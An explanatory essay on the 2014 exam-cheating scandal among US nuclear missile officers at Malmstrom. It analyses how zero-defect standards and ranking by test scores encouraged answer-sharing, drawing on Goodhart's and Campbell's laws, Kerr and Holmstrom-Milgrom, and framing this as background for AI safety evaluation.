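# How zero-defect testing and inspection led to falsification in US nuclear forces, with lessons for AI safety evaluation

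## Missile crews, their exams and the inspection of nuclear units

The US Air Force operates nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. It has long used written exams, simulator sessions and inspections to establish that crews and units are fit to handle the weapons. By the early 2010s commanders held missile crews to a zero-defect standard, which allowed no error in any task, however small its effect on the mission. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly exams. Lowther (2015), who served on the team that investigated the cheating, writes in *A year later* that the officers wanted perfect marks and that none of them cheated in order to pass. Official reviews in 2014 also found that many units had come to treat inspections as their mission.

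AI developers now depend on tests in a similar way. An AI safety evaluation checks whether a system has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully, and the developer uses the result to decide whether to release the system or what safeguards it needs.

### The work of a missileer

A missileer is an Air Force officer who stands 24-hour duty tours, called "alerts", in an underground launch center that controls ICBMs. Missileers work in pairs, a crew commander and a deputy, and in early 2014 they typically stood eight alerts a month. Most are between 22 and 27 years old, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, and they arrive at their first base after about 100 days of initial training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

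University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes a crew's day, which begins with a briefing on the world situation, the weather and the maintenance under way. The crew then drives to the launch center, which can be more than 100 miles from the base. Guards check the officers' identities before the officers take an elevator down to a capsule behind a blast door. During the handover from the previous crew, the arriving officers review the status of every missile, count the classified documents, and examine the seals on the launch panels for signs of tampering. They then secure the box of launch keys with two combination locks, so that neither officer can open it alone.

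After that, the work is mostly monitoring. The crew watches for faults and security alarms at its ten missiles, keeps track of repair teams, and runs daily electronic checks, including one that confirms the crew could stop a launch.

In 2014 the Air Force had 450 Minuteman III missiles, divided equally among three wings: the 90th at F.E. Warren in Wyoming, the 91st at Minot in North Dakota and the 341st at Malmstrom. Each wing had three squadrons, each led by a lieutenant colonel and responsible for 50 missiles and five launch centers. Malmstrom had roughly 190 missileers, and the whole force had about 500. The wings reported to a headquarters, 20th Air Force, which reported to Air Force Global Strike Command, which was in charge of both the missiles and the nuclear bombers.

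Everyone who works with the weapons must also be certified as fit for nuclear duty under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). Commanders can suspend the certification for reasons such as bad debts, a death in the family or a medicine that causes drowsiness, and they restore it once the problem has passed.

### Why errors count for so much

The exams and inspections are strict, most obviously because the units handle nuclear weapons. The Independent Review of the nuclear forces that retired Gen. Larry Welch and retired Adm. John Harvey led for the Department of Defense (2014) found that crews themselves accepted the need for very high standards, because the mission is too important to fail and the force must be ready at every moment.

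Missileers train for a launch that their presence is meant to prevent, so they have no record of performance in the task that matters most. A bomber pilot, by contrast, accumulates flying hours that a superior can examine. Commanders have to judge missile crews by substitutes, mainly exams, simulator sessions and inspections, which therefore carry more weight than they would in a job with visible results.

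Not every mistake by a missileer is dangerous. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, then head of Global Strike Command, called the attempt to eliminate all human error unrealistic. He argued that the missile force already allows for individual mistakes through the design of the weapon system, standard procedures and teamwork. A second officer sits in the same capsule, and other launch centers belong to the same network. A wrong answer on a written exam is even less likely to lead to an accident than a mistake on duty.

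### The monthly tests

Missileers took three written exams every month, or 36 a year, known as the monthly proficiency tests. One covered the missiles, another the codes that crews would use to launch them, and the third emergency war orders, the procedures for acting on a launch command. Former launch officers described the format to Time. The exams on missiles and codes were open-book, but the technical orders ran to thousands of pages, so an officer had to know where to look. The exam on war orders was closed-book and given in a classified room called "the vault". Each exam had 20 to 30 questions, most of them multiple-choice, and took about 90 minutes. Officers usually took it at the base in groups of 30 to 40.

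The pass mark was 90 percent, which allowed three wrong answers on a 30-question exam and two on a 20-question exam. A single mistake lowered a score to about 97 percent on the longer exam and 95 percent on the shorter one. This left very little room between a perfect score and a failing one, and two officers who knew the material equally well could score differently because one misread a question. Some exams were still scored to two decimal places. The questions also changed from month to month, and Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating* reported the Air Force's caution that scores would vary as a result.

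Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room* (2014) that the exams checked each month whether crew members could carry out the nuclear mission, and that they covered concepts from recurring training. The exams were thus meant to find gaps in knowledge while there was time to fill them. Gen. Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, said at a Department of Defense briefing in January 2014 that the historical pass rate was about 97 percent.

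Crews also had to show their knowledge in practice. Every qualified missileer at Malmstrom had a monthly session, or "ride", in the Missile Procedures Trainer, a full mock-up of a launch center. Tasks ranged from reporting a fault at one site to launching a squadron's missiles. Instructors graded each ride, and senior supervisors from the wing routinely watched. According to Welsh, the rides covered the same operational procedures as the written exams.

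Until the changes described in NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014), the Air Force recorded each officer's score on written tests, and commanders used the scores in deciding whom to promote. The officers who ran the training belonged to a separate support squadron. The Independent Review criticized this arrangement because it gave the commander responsible for a crew's performance no part in training that crew.

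### The inspections

Inspections assess whole units, unlike exams, which test individuals. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, described how the inspection system should work in *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008). A unit's commander should run an internal program of inspections and exercises and understand the unit's condition better than anyone else. Outside inspectors should then confirm or reject the commander's assessment. The Board warned that the system is not working if senior leaders depend on inspectors as their main source of knowledge about a unit.

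Inspectors check a nuclear unit's surety, meaning whether it keeps its weapons safe, secure and reliable from day to day. They also check whether the unit could carry out its wartime task. The Air Force and the Navy each have separate inspections for the two, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body outside the services, does its own surety inspections.

| Inspection | Who runs it | What it examines | Interval | Rating |
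|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Surety Inspection (NSI) | The Air Force command above the unit | Weapons handling, maintenance, storage, security, PRP | 18 months (2008) | Satisfactory or unsatisfactory in 2008; pass or fail in January 2014, with separate grades in eight areas |
| Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection (DNSI) | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | The same activities, usually at the same time as an NSI | 60 months (2008); 54 months (2014) | A separate report, which does not set the unit's official rating |
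| Operational Readiness Inspection (ORI) | The Air Force command above the unit | Ability to carry out the wartime mission | 36 months (2008), alongside every second NSI | Graded; Malmstrom received "excellent" in November 2013 |
| Navy Technical Proficiency Inspection (NTPI) | Navy, with Defense Threat Reduction Agency inspectors taking part | Nuclear weapons work by a missile submarine's crew | 15 or 18 months (2008) | A single joint report; each finding must cite a Navy instruction or manual |
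| Tactical Readiness Evaluation (TRE) | Navy | The crew's readiness for its wartime mission | 15 months (2008), usually at the end of a patrol | A report to the submarine's squadron, group and higher commanders |

The Defense Science Board gave two intervals for the NTPI, 18 months in its overview of inspections and 15 months in its discussion of the Navy. Bomber wings had their own version of the readiness inspection, also on a 36-month cycle. The Board wanted all Air Force readiness inspections to return to an 18-month cycle, the interval for bombers during the Cold War.

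Air Force inspections are much larger than Navy ones. In 2008 a typical Air Force NSI lasted six to eight days and involved 65 to 80 inspectors, while a Navy NTPI took three or four days and 12 to 15 inspectors. This is partly because the Navy inspects one submarine crew at a time, while the Air Force inspects a whole wing along with its base and missile field. Air Force teams later grew, and by 2014 an NSI at a wing in the United States could involve up to 90 inspectors from three organizations.

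A wing of several thousand people could fail an NSI because of one part of the wing, and the overall rating did not show which part. Malmstrom failed in August 2013 because of errors in a security exercise, which were unrelated to the missile crews' procedures, and passed a repeat inspection in October. Minot passed its NSI in January 2014, with "outstanding" in two of the eight graded areas and "excellent" in the other six. Poor administration of the PRP was also enough to fail a unit, and commanders lost their jobs over it, according to University of Arkansas Press.

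### From the Minot flight to the reviews of 2014

The inspection system that missileers knew in 2014 owed much to an accident in the bomber force.

- August 2007: Crews at Minot loaded cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody had authorized the transfer. A U.S. Air Force investigation held Minot's 5th Bomb Wing responsible.
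- March 2008: Officials discovered that the military had mistakenly shipped nuclear-related parts to Taiwan. The Secretary of the Air Force and the service's chief of staff eventually resigned.
- 2008 to 2013: The Air Force made nuclear inspections more frequent and more demanding. In 2009 it created Global Strike Command to bring missiles and bombers under one headquarters.
- January 2014: Agents looking into illegal drugs found exam answers on a Malmstrom missileer's phone. On 15 January the Air Force announced that 34 officers were involved. By 30 January the number had reached 92, nearly half of the missileers at the base, including those who had known of the sharing and kept silent.
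- February 2014: Lt. Gen. Mike Holmes completed the commander-directed investigation into the cheating and its causes. The Navy, meanwhile, disclosed that sailors had allegedly cheated on a reactor exam in Charleston, South Carolina.
- March to June 2014: Global Strike Command finished its Force Improvement Program, which collected proposals from airmen at the bases. An internal Pentagon review followed in April, and Welch and Harvey delivered the Independent Review on 2 June.

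Lowther counted five reports, totaling almost 1,000 pages, and noted that earlier studies had already made many of the same recommendations. The reports had different purposes, which affects how they can be used as evidence. The commander-directed investigation examined why officers had cheated. The Force Improvement Program dealt with morale and working conditions and did not examine misconduct. The Independent Review covered both the Navy and the Air Force and drew largely on what service members told reviewers during visits.

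### Goodhart's law and two ways to satisfy a measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975. Central banks had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and hoped to use them to manage the economy. Goodhart remarked that such a relationship tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar general form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities.

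A thirty-question missile exam can sample only a small part of what a missileer has to know. The score is a fair estimate of an officer's overall knowledge as long as officers prepare for the whole subject and answer unaided. If their careers depend on the score, they have a reason to target those thirty questions, and scores can then rise without any gain in knowledge.

Falsification means making a score, record or rating misrepresent the person or unit it describes. When a Malmstrom officer texted exam answers to 16 others, any score that a recipient earned by using them was false, because it credited the recipient with knowledge that the exam had not tested.

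Compliance theater is work that satisfies an inspector but adds little or nothing to safety, even when every record is true. The Independent Review found an example in the PRP, where units had to keep medical records on paper as well as electronically. Staff justified the paper copies as a safeguard against computer failure. The reviewers were not convinced, since other electronic record systems manage the same risk, and thought it more likely that the copies existed to let inspectors read through entire files. If so, nobody deceived anyone. The paper files were accurate, but maintaining them took up staff time.

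## How a pass mark of 90 percent became a demand for 100

The pass mark identified which missileers were qualified, but with a historical pass rate of about 97 percent, it gave commanders little help in deciding whom to advance. They also had each officer's percentage score on file. Once they ranked officers by those scores, a 90 hurt an officer's chances even though it was a passing score.

### Ranking officers who had nearly all passed

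The Department of Defense's Independent Review found that the ICBM career field did not have room for every officer who hoped to stay after a first tour. In the bomber force, advancement depended largely on experience. To become an aircraft commander, a B-52 co-pilot needed 600 flying hours, at least 60 sorties in the aircraft and the wing commander's recommendation. An instructor pilot needed 1,200 hours. The reviewers urged the Air Force to set similar experience requirements for missileers.

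At a Department of Defense briefing on 30 January 2014, after private sessions with airmen at the missile bases, Secretary James said that commanders used test scores as the top factor in deciding who got promoted, "if not the sole differentiator". For example, James said, an officer who always scores 100 gets promoted over one who scores some 100s, some 95s and some 90s.

Under the written rules, the officer with the mixed record had done nothing wrong. Officers who failed a test had to retrain and pass another before going back on alert. A low pass had no formal consequence, but it could be humiliating. Lt. Daniel Sharp told NPR that in his first year at F.E. Warren, he heard that a 90 made him "a D student" and that others would treat him as one.

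Ranking by score also gives officers a reason to keep raising their scores until they reach 100. If most officers in a squadron score 97, an officer who wants to stand out has to score higher. Commanders could therefore create a demand for perfect scores without asking for them, but in practice they also asked openly. Lt. Col. Barry Little, who headed training at F.E. Warren, said that "perfection is the standard" had been a slogan in the missile force for 40 years. Both the slogan and the ranking pushed officers toward perfect scores, and the available evidence does not show how much each contributed.

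The evidence that test scores decided promotions is testimony. James heard the same account at every base, so the problem was probably not purely local, but neither of James's briefings included promotion records. At the second Department of Defense briefing, in March, James said more cautiously that scores had been the sole differentiator "in some cases". James also did not say whether "promotion" meant a higher rank or a better position within the wing. General Wilson described the need for 100 as the crews' perception, and James answered that it was more than that. Whether the need was real or only perceived may not have mattered much to the officers taking the exams, since believing that a 95 would end a career was enough to make them chase the last five points.

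The scores were also a weak basis for ranking officers because each wing wrote its own exams. Officers at Malmstrom and Minot could study the same procedures in the same month and then answer different questions, so a one-point difference between their scores meant very little.

### What a higher score could earn

Much of the reward for doing well was doing less of the job. An instructor stood two alerts a month instead of the usual eight, or about 72 fewer a year. The Independent Review observed that crews tried to be the best at their duties so that they could spend less time on them.

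Missileers also believed that those who spent the least time on crew duty had the best chance of staying in the missile field, and the reviewers found considerable evidence that they were right. Some missileers became instructors or evaluators while they were still deputies, before they had commanded a crew, and the reviewers recommended ending that practice. Officers could therefore be competing for a much better working life before they had much of a record for superiors to judge.

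### What the January 2014 retest implies about honest scores

A retest in January 2014 can be used to estimate how often an honest officer would have scored 100. Within 48 hours of learning about the cheating, headquarters gave missileers at all three wings an unannounced exam. Officials above the wings had written it, so nobody at Malmstrom could have passed the answers around in advance. *Missileer Retesting Nearly Complete* (Garamone, 2014) reported that 472 officers had taken it by 16 January and 21 had failed, a pass rate of 95.6 percent.

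The average score is less clear. Wilson gave it as 95 percent, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gave it as 95.5 percent. James had used 95.5 percent for the pass rate, so somebody may have confused the two. According to the magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, the officers whom the Air Force had already suspended did not take the retest, so it could not show how they would have done. Wilson therefore went too far when he said the retest had shown that none of the officers needed to cheat to pass.

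The pass rate can be turned into an estimate of ability with a simple model. Suppose that an exam has 30 questions, that every officer has the same probability p of answering any question correctly, and that getting one question right or wrong has no effect on the others. The probability of a perfect exam is then p³⁰. An officer passes with no more than three wrong answers, so the probability of passing is:

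P(pass) = p³⁰ + 30p²⁹(1 − p) + 435p²⁸(1 − p)² + 4,060p²⁷(1 − p)³

The four terms are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three wrong answers. P(pass) equals 95.6 percent when p is about 95.5 percent, close to the average score that officials reported. An officer at this level gets a perfect score on about one exam in four, and on three exams in the same month about 1.6 percent of the time.

| Share of questions the officer answers correctly | Chance of passing one exam | Chance of a perfect exam | Chance of three perfect exams in a month |
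|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | 95.6% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 96% | 96.9% | 29% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 55% | 16% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 74% | 40% |

These numbers depend on the assumptions. On one of the 20-question exams, the same pass rate is consistent with an officer who answers 96 percent of questions correctly. That officer would get a perfect score on one exam 44 percent of the time and on three in a month about 9 percent of the time. Officers had no chance to prepare for the retest, so their honest scores on a normal monthly exam may have been somewhat higher.

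The least realistic assumption is that all officers were equally good. If half of them instead answer 98 percent of questions correctly and the other half about 94.4 percent, the overall pass rate is still 95.6 percent, but the average chance of three perfect exams in a month rises to about 8 percent. If nine officers in ten are at 98 percent and the tenth is at 89 percent, it rises to about 15 percent. The figure of 1.6 percent is therefore best read as a low estimate. Even in the most favorable of these cases, about 85 percent of officers would miss at least one question in a month without cheating.

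Results from Minot give a rough check on the model. During the inspection there in January, more than 300 crew members took another test. Their average score was 96 percent, and 99 percent of them passed. For that average, the model predicts a pass rate of about 97 percent, so the real scores were bunched a little more tightly than in the model. Questions of unequal difficulty would have that effect. They would also make a perfect exam slightly rarer for an officer with a given average, because even a strong officer can miss a hard question.

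### Telling a 99 percent officer from a 98 percent one

Scores near the top of the scale also don't reliably show which officer is better. An officer who answers 99 percent of questions correctly will miss an average of 0.9 of the 90 questions in a month, and one who answers 98 percent correctly will miss 1.8. The expected difference is less than one question, so a single misreading can erase it.

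Under the same model, the stronger officer has the higher total in about 59 percent of months, the two tie in 23 percent, and the weaker officer has the higher total in 18 percent. A commander who compared one month's scores would therefore fail to identify the better officer about two times in five. If a wing had equal numbers of both kinds of officer and picked its instructors from everyone with a perfect month, about 29 percent of those eligible would be the weaker, 98 percent officers who had been lucky.

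Over a full year of 1,080 questions, the stronger officer would have the higher total about 97 percent of the time. A commander could therefore rank the two quite reliably by averaging a year of honest scores, but one extra correct answer in a hundred probably should not decide who becomes an instructor.

Even an officer who answers 99 percent of questions correctly would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of scoring 100 on all 36 exams in a year. To have an even chance, an officer would need to answer about 99.94 percent of questions correctly. The officer in James's example, who scores 100 all the time, would be extremely rare if the exams were hard enough to produce the retest's results and everyone worked alone. Such a record would more plausibly come from easy questions or outside help. If commanders treated it as evidence of superior knowledge, they were rewarding a result that very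 few honest officers could achieve.

### Exams that grew harder when too many people passed

The Independent Review found that people who set exams in the nuclear forces responded to clusters of scores near 100 by writing harder questions, and that these questions were often less relevant to the work.

The detailed evidence comes from the Navy. Sailors who ran nuclear propulsion plants told the reviewers that examiners adjusted the tests to reach a chosen average grade and failure rate. If too many people passed, outside organizations would cite the high grades and few failures as proof that the exam program was not rigorous. So when sailors studied harder, the tests became harder and less useful. They came to include obscure questions and required sailors to memorize procedures and checklists that they were not supposed to perform from memory when operating the plant.

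The reviewers described the same problem in the Air Force's nuclear forces in one sentence. They found tests that relied too much on rote memorization and nuanced questions, and that became harder when results seemed too good. They based this mainly on what service members told them, and did not publish a comparison of old and new exams. Their account does not show how fast the missile exams changed, or at which bases.

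A small increase in difficulty matters much more when the target is 100 percent than when it is 90. If harder questions reduce an officer's accuracy from 98 to 96 percent, the chance of passing an exam falls only from 99.7 to 96.9 percent, but the chance of three perfect exams in a month falls from 16 to 2.5 percent. An examiner who looked only at the pass rate would miss most of the effect on officers who needed 100. Shared answers could make this worse, because they raised scores and made the exams look easy. Examiners who responded with harder questions then gave officers another reason to want help.

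### Campbell's law and Kerr's folly

The psychologist Donald Campbell had described this pattern decades earlier, in his work on how governments could tell whether their social programs worked. He set out what became known as Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in May 1974. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the law and note that it arguably predates Goodhart's.

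Campbell claimed that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure they face to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. At Malmstrom the corrupted number was the exam score and the process was training, which could suffer even where every score was genuine. James said that the missile force had lost the distinction between training, where people make mistakes in order to learn, and testing, where they show that they can do the job. Wilson added in March that the monthly simulator sessions had also turned into evaluations. Wilson said that fear of failure kept airmen from identifying their weaknesses and working on them. An officer who did not understand a procedure had a good reason to hide that from the people who could have explained it.

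*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, by the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995), updates a 1975 article and collects cases in which an organization rewards one kind of behavior while wanting another. Universities hope that students will learn, but employers and graduate schools reward grades. Students respond by keeping files of old exams, buying term papers and plagiarizing, which Kerr considered personally rational under such a system. The missile force likewise hoped for knowledgeable crews but rewarded high scores.

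Kerr listed four causes of these failures, and three of them fit the missile exams well. Managers are drawn to simple, objective numbers such as test scores. They also reward what they can see, and a commander could see an exam score much more easily than a crew's judgment during a night underground. The third cause is hypocrisy, where the people giving the reward are getting what they actually want. The Independent Review found something close to this when it concluded that leaders demanded zero mistakes primarily to reduce the risk of outside criticism. Perfect scores would serve that purpose whether or not the crews had learned more. Kerr's fourth cause, a concern for fairness or morality over efficiency, is less obviously relevant here.

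Kerr described an insurance company that gave outstanding employees a 5 percent raise and above-average employees 4 percent. Many employees did not think the extra point was worth the effort. In the missile force, by contrast, a few points on an exam could decide who stood six fewer alerts a month. Kerr also cautioned that formal rewards do not determine everything people do, and about half of Malmstrom's missileers worked under the same incentives and were never implicated.

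### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort

Kerr argued from examples, but the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a mathematical model of the same problem. In their model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. Rewarding a measured task encourages hard work on it but also draws effort away from the other tasks.

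In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, written as a list t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The effort produces a benefit B(t) for the employer. The employer cannot see the effort itself, but sees a set of signals:

x = μ(t) + ε

Here μ(t) is what the signals would show on average, and ε is random error. The employer pays a fixed amount β plus a weight α on each signal, so the wage is αᵀx + β. To the worker, who dislikes risk to a degree r, this arrangement is worth:

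αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

The last term is the cost of having an income that partly depends on luck. Σ represents the size of the errors and how they are related. The best contract maximizes the combined gain to both sides, B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα, given that the worker will choose the effort that maximizes αᵀμ(t) − C(t).

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrated the model with teachers, who can teach basic skills that appear on a standardized test and higher-order thinking that does not. If only the first kind of teaching is measurable, so that x = t₁ + ε, the best weight to put on the test is:

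α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and σ² is the variance of the error in the test. The most important term, C₁₂, is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, as when both have to be done in the same evening, and negative if it makes the other easier.

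For example, let C₁₁ and C₂₂ equal 1 and C₁₂ equal ½, and suppose the test has no error. If both tasks are equally valuable, with B₁ and B₂ equal to 1, the best weight is ½. If the unmeasured task is twice as valuable, the best weight is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If the tasks are equally valuable but the test has error, with rσ² equal to 1, the best weight falls from ½ to about 0.29.

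For a missileer, the measured task was preparing for the exams. The unmeasured tasks included using judgment on alert, helping a less experienced partner, and finding and admitting gaps in one's own knowledge. Under the model, there were therefore two reasons to put little weight on small score differences: they contained a lot of luck, and chasing them could take effort away from the unmeasured tasks.

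The strength of the second reason depends on whether studying for the exams also made officers better at the job. If it did, C₁₂ was negative, and rewarding scores made more sense. Crews have to look up faults in the technical orders while on alert, so practicing this is useful. Memorizing obscure details is much less useful, so the move toward obscure questions would have weakened the case for rewarding scores. There is some evidence that basic skills had not suffered. In January 2014, inspectors at Minot assessed 12 crew members in the simulator and recorded no errors. But a simulator evaluation is also a measured task, so it reveals little about what officers did when nobody was grading them.

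Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage, with no reward for measured results, can be the best contract. Their example is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured qualities are essential, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to neglect them. The result holds only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The Independent Review's description of proud, committed crews suggests that missileers would have done so.

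The model fits the missileers' case imperfectly. In the model, pay rises steadily with the measured result, but missileers were competing for a limited number of positions, so one extra point could make no difference or could decide the outcome. The basic version also leaves out cheating, though Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who manipulate the measure. They mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave students answers to questions on a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

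### Four ways a score can lose its meaning

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several processes that people tend to group under Goodhart's law. They write G for the true goal and M for the measure. In the missile force, G was an officer's ability to do the job and M was the exam score.

- Regressional: The measure is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so picking the people with the highest scores also picks the luckiest. The 98 percent officers with a perfect month are an example. This happens even if nobody changes their behavior.
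- Extremal: The measure follows the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. The difference between 75 and 95 percent on a missile exam probably reflects knowledge. The difference between 97 and 100 may have more to do with careful reading or familiarity with an examiner's favorite traps.
- Causal: The person in charge intervenes in a way that changes how the measure and the goal are related. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, after which scores on two different tests may be less closely related than before. A wing that drilled its officers in exam technique would have the same problem.
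- Adversarial: Other people with their own goals act on the measure. In the "cobra effect", the person in charge creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

The cobra effect best describes answer-sharing. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the reward adds the measure, M, to the agent's existing goal, G_A, so the new goal is G_A + M. The agent then looks for any way to raise M, including ways the person in charge never considered. One way for a missileer to get a perfect score was to receive the answers by text message.

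*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of these categories, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional error does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection is reasonable, since random error exists even when no authority puts pressure on the measure. Luck is still relevant to the missile exams, because ranking by tiny score differences would have been unreliable even if nobody had cheated.

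The size of the gap between a measure and its goal also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that frequent, very large gaps favor the strong form. Their result does not apply directly to exam scores, which cannot go above 100, but the comparison is helpful because a shared set of answers can give a perfect score to an officer who would otherwise fail, whereas luck usually moves a score by a few points.

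Asking more questions reduces the role of luck, which is why a year of honest scores separates the 98 and 99 percent officers so much better than a month does. But a longer exam doesn't correct for shared answers, because an officer with a complete answer key can get 300 questions right as easily as 30.

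## How pressure for perfect scores turned into shared answers

Missileers at Malmstrom had been exchanging exam answers for about two years when investigators found out, largely by accident. In 2013, agents investigating drug use by two young officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California found messages on their phones to or from 11 others at six more bases, including two at Malmstrom, according to the Associated Press's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Agents then searched the phones of missileers at Malmstrom and found exam material. Investigators thought the cheating might have stayed hidden without the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

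General Holmes led the commander-directed investigation and had about a month to explain what had happened. Holmes's team visited all three missile wings and the training school at Vandenberg, ran focus groups and surveyed the crews. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a master's thesis for the Air Force's Air University, quotes the team's report at length.

### The four officers at the center

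The investigators nicknamed four junior launch officers "the librarians". Lowther, one of the seven investigators, told Burns (2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*) that they were the hub of the exchanges. The four officers sent answers as text messages and photographs. At a Department of Defense briefing on 27 March 2014, General Wilson said officials had first dated the sharing to August and September 2013. Forensic analysis of the phones then showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

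One message included a photograph of a classified answer. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*, ten officers had sent or received a classified answer without safeguards, so the case concerned the handling of secrets as well as the honesty of exam scores.

The exam schedule probably made sharing easier. About 190 missileers took each exam in groups of 30 to 40, so the wing would have needed around five or six sittings. If the questions were the same in every sitting, an officer who took the exam early could have shared answers with everyone who took it later.

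Wilson thought the four officers played a decisive part in the incident. Three of them were also under investigation for illegal drugs, and he said it probably would not have happened if those officers had been removed. Fujii-Takamoto's summary of the written report instead links three of the four to classified material and only one to drugs. All four hired lawyers at the outset, so the investigators could not interview them and had to rely on the phones and on what other officers said.

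Many officers supplied answers, not just the few well-connected ones who could spread them quickly. In the cases that Holmes's team upheld, 32 officers had sent answers, and at least 28 of them were not among the four librarians. The officers came from all three routes into the Air Force's officer corps (its academy, university training programs and Officer Training School), so a failure of honor training at one of them would not explain the cheating.

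### Who cheated and who kept silent

The published totals differ because officials kept finding new cases, and because some totals include officers whom the investigators later cleared.

- 15 January 2014: 34 officers. One had texted answers to 16 others, and another 17 had known about it without reporting it, according to University of New Mexico's *Air Force Cheating Classroom Exercise*.
- 30 January: 92 officers. Officials suspected roughly 40 of cheating and thought the rest had probably known, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 Missileers Implicated in Cheating Scandal* reported.
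- 26 February: 98 officers. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI) kept ten cases and gave the other 88 to Holmes's team, which upheld the allegations in 79 and found nine unsubstantiated.
- 27 March: 100 officers. OSI now had nine cases and Air Force commanders had 91, including those of the nine cleared officers.

Of the 91 officers whose cases their commanders handled, nine were cleared and 82 faced discipline, the number Burns gave. Adding OSI's nine cases to those 82 also gives 91, so 91 can mean either the cases under commanders or the officers not cleared.

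The 79 upheld cases are the most informative, because investigators had reviewed the evidence in each. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gave this breakdown:

| What the officer did | Number of officers |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Received answers | 30 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
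| Knew about the sharing and did not report it | 5 |

In total, 71 officers, about 37 percent of Malmstrom's missileers, sent or received answers. Three others tried to get answers, and five knew about the cheating but said nothing. In late January, officials had thought that more officers had kept silent about the cheating than had taken part in it.

The type of evidence may explain part of this change. A phone shows who received an answer, but it rarely shows who heard about the sharing in conversation, so the true number of bystanders was probably higher than five. The number of officers who cheated is also uncertain, since receiving an answer doesn't prove that someone used it. Wilson said that a few of the 79 had taken part once and that others may have done so many times.

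By February 2015, 16 officers had received nonjudicial punishment, including a reprimand and loss of pay, and most of the others had received milder administrative action, according to Lowther. The Air Force also removed nine leaders at Malmstrom for inadequate oversight and accepted the wing commander's resignation, although none of the ten had taken part in the cheating.

### From checking a colleague's paper to texting the answers

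Sharing answers by phone grew out of an older habit of helping junior officers. Edward Warren, who served at F.E. Warren from 2009 to 2013, described the habit in NPR's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014). Most often, a senior officer checked a junior officer's answers before they were handed in and suggested another look at number 5 or number 11. Other officers hid answers in their flight suits or looked over someone's shoulder. Seven of the eight former missile officers NPR reached admitted to some kind of cheating. They had served over several decades, but eight people willing to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample.

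New officers could learn about this help before they took their first monthly exam. Warren had just finished initial training when an instructor mentioned that people cheated at the missile bases. Holmes's team heard similar accounts in its focus groups and reported that instructors at Vandenberg had "conditioned" some students to expect help on tests and pressure to score 100. The team made no formal finding about the course. Holmes was vice commander of Air Education and Training Command, which ran the course, so his team was not entirely independent on this subject.

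According to the investigators, several features of crew life made helping one another on exams seem reasonable. Missileers worked in pairs on alert but took exams alone. Crew commanders and their less experienced deputies took identical exams, which gave commanders a reason to help. Squadrons had very few mid-ranking officers, so lieutenants and captains mostly looked to one another for guidance and were more loyal to one another than to their leaders. Higher headquarters had not clearly explained what help was allowed.

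Senior officers also took each exam as a group before the crews did, to check that it was fair. Fujii-Takamoto notes that crews saw this as leaders helping one another. Junior officers may therefore have learned that working together on an exam was normal.

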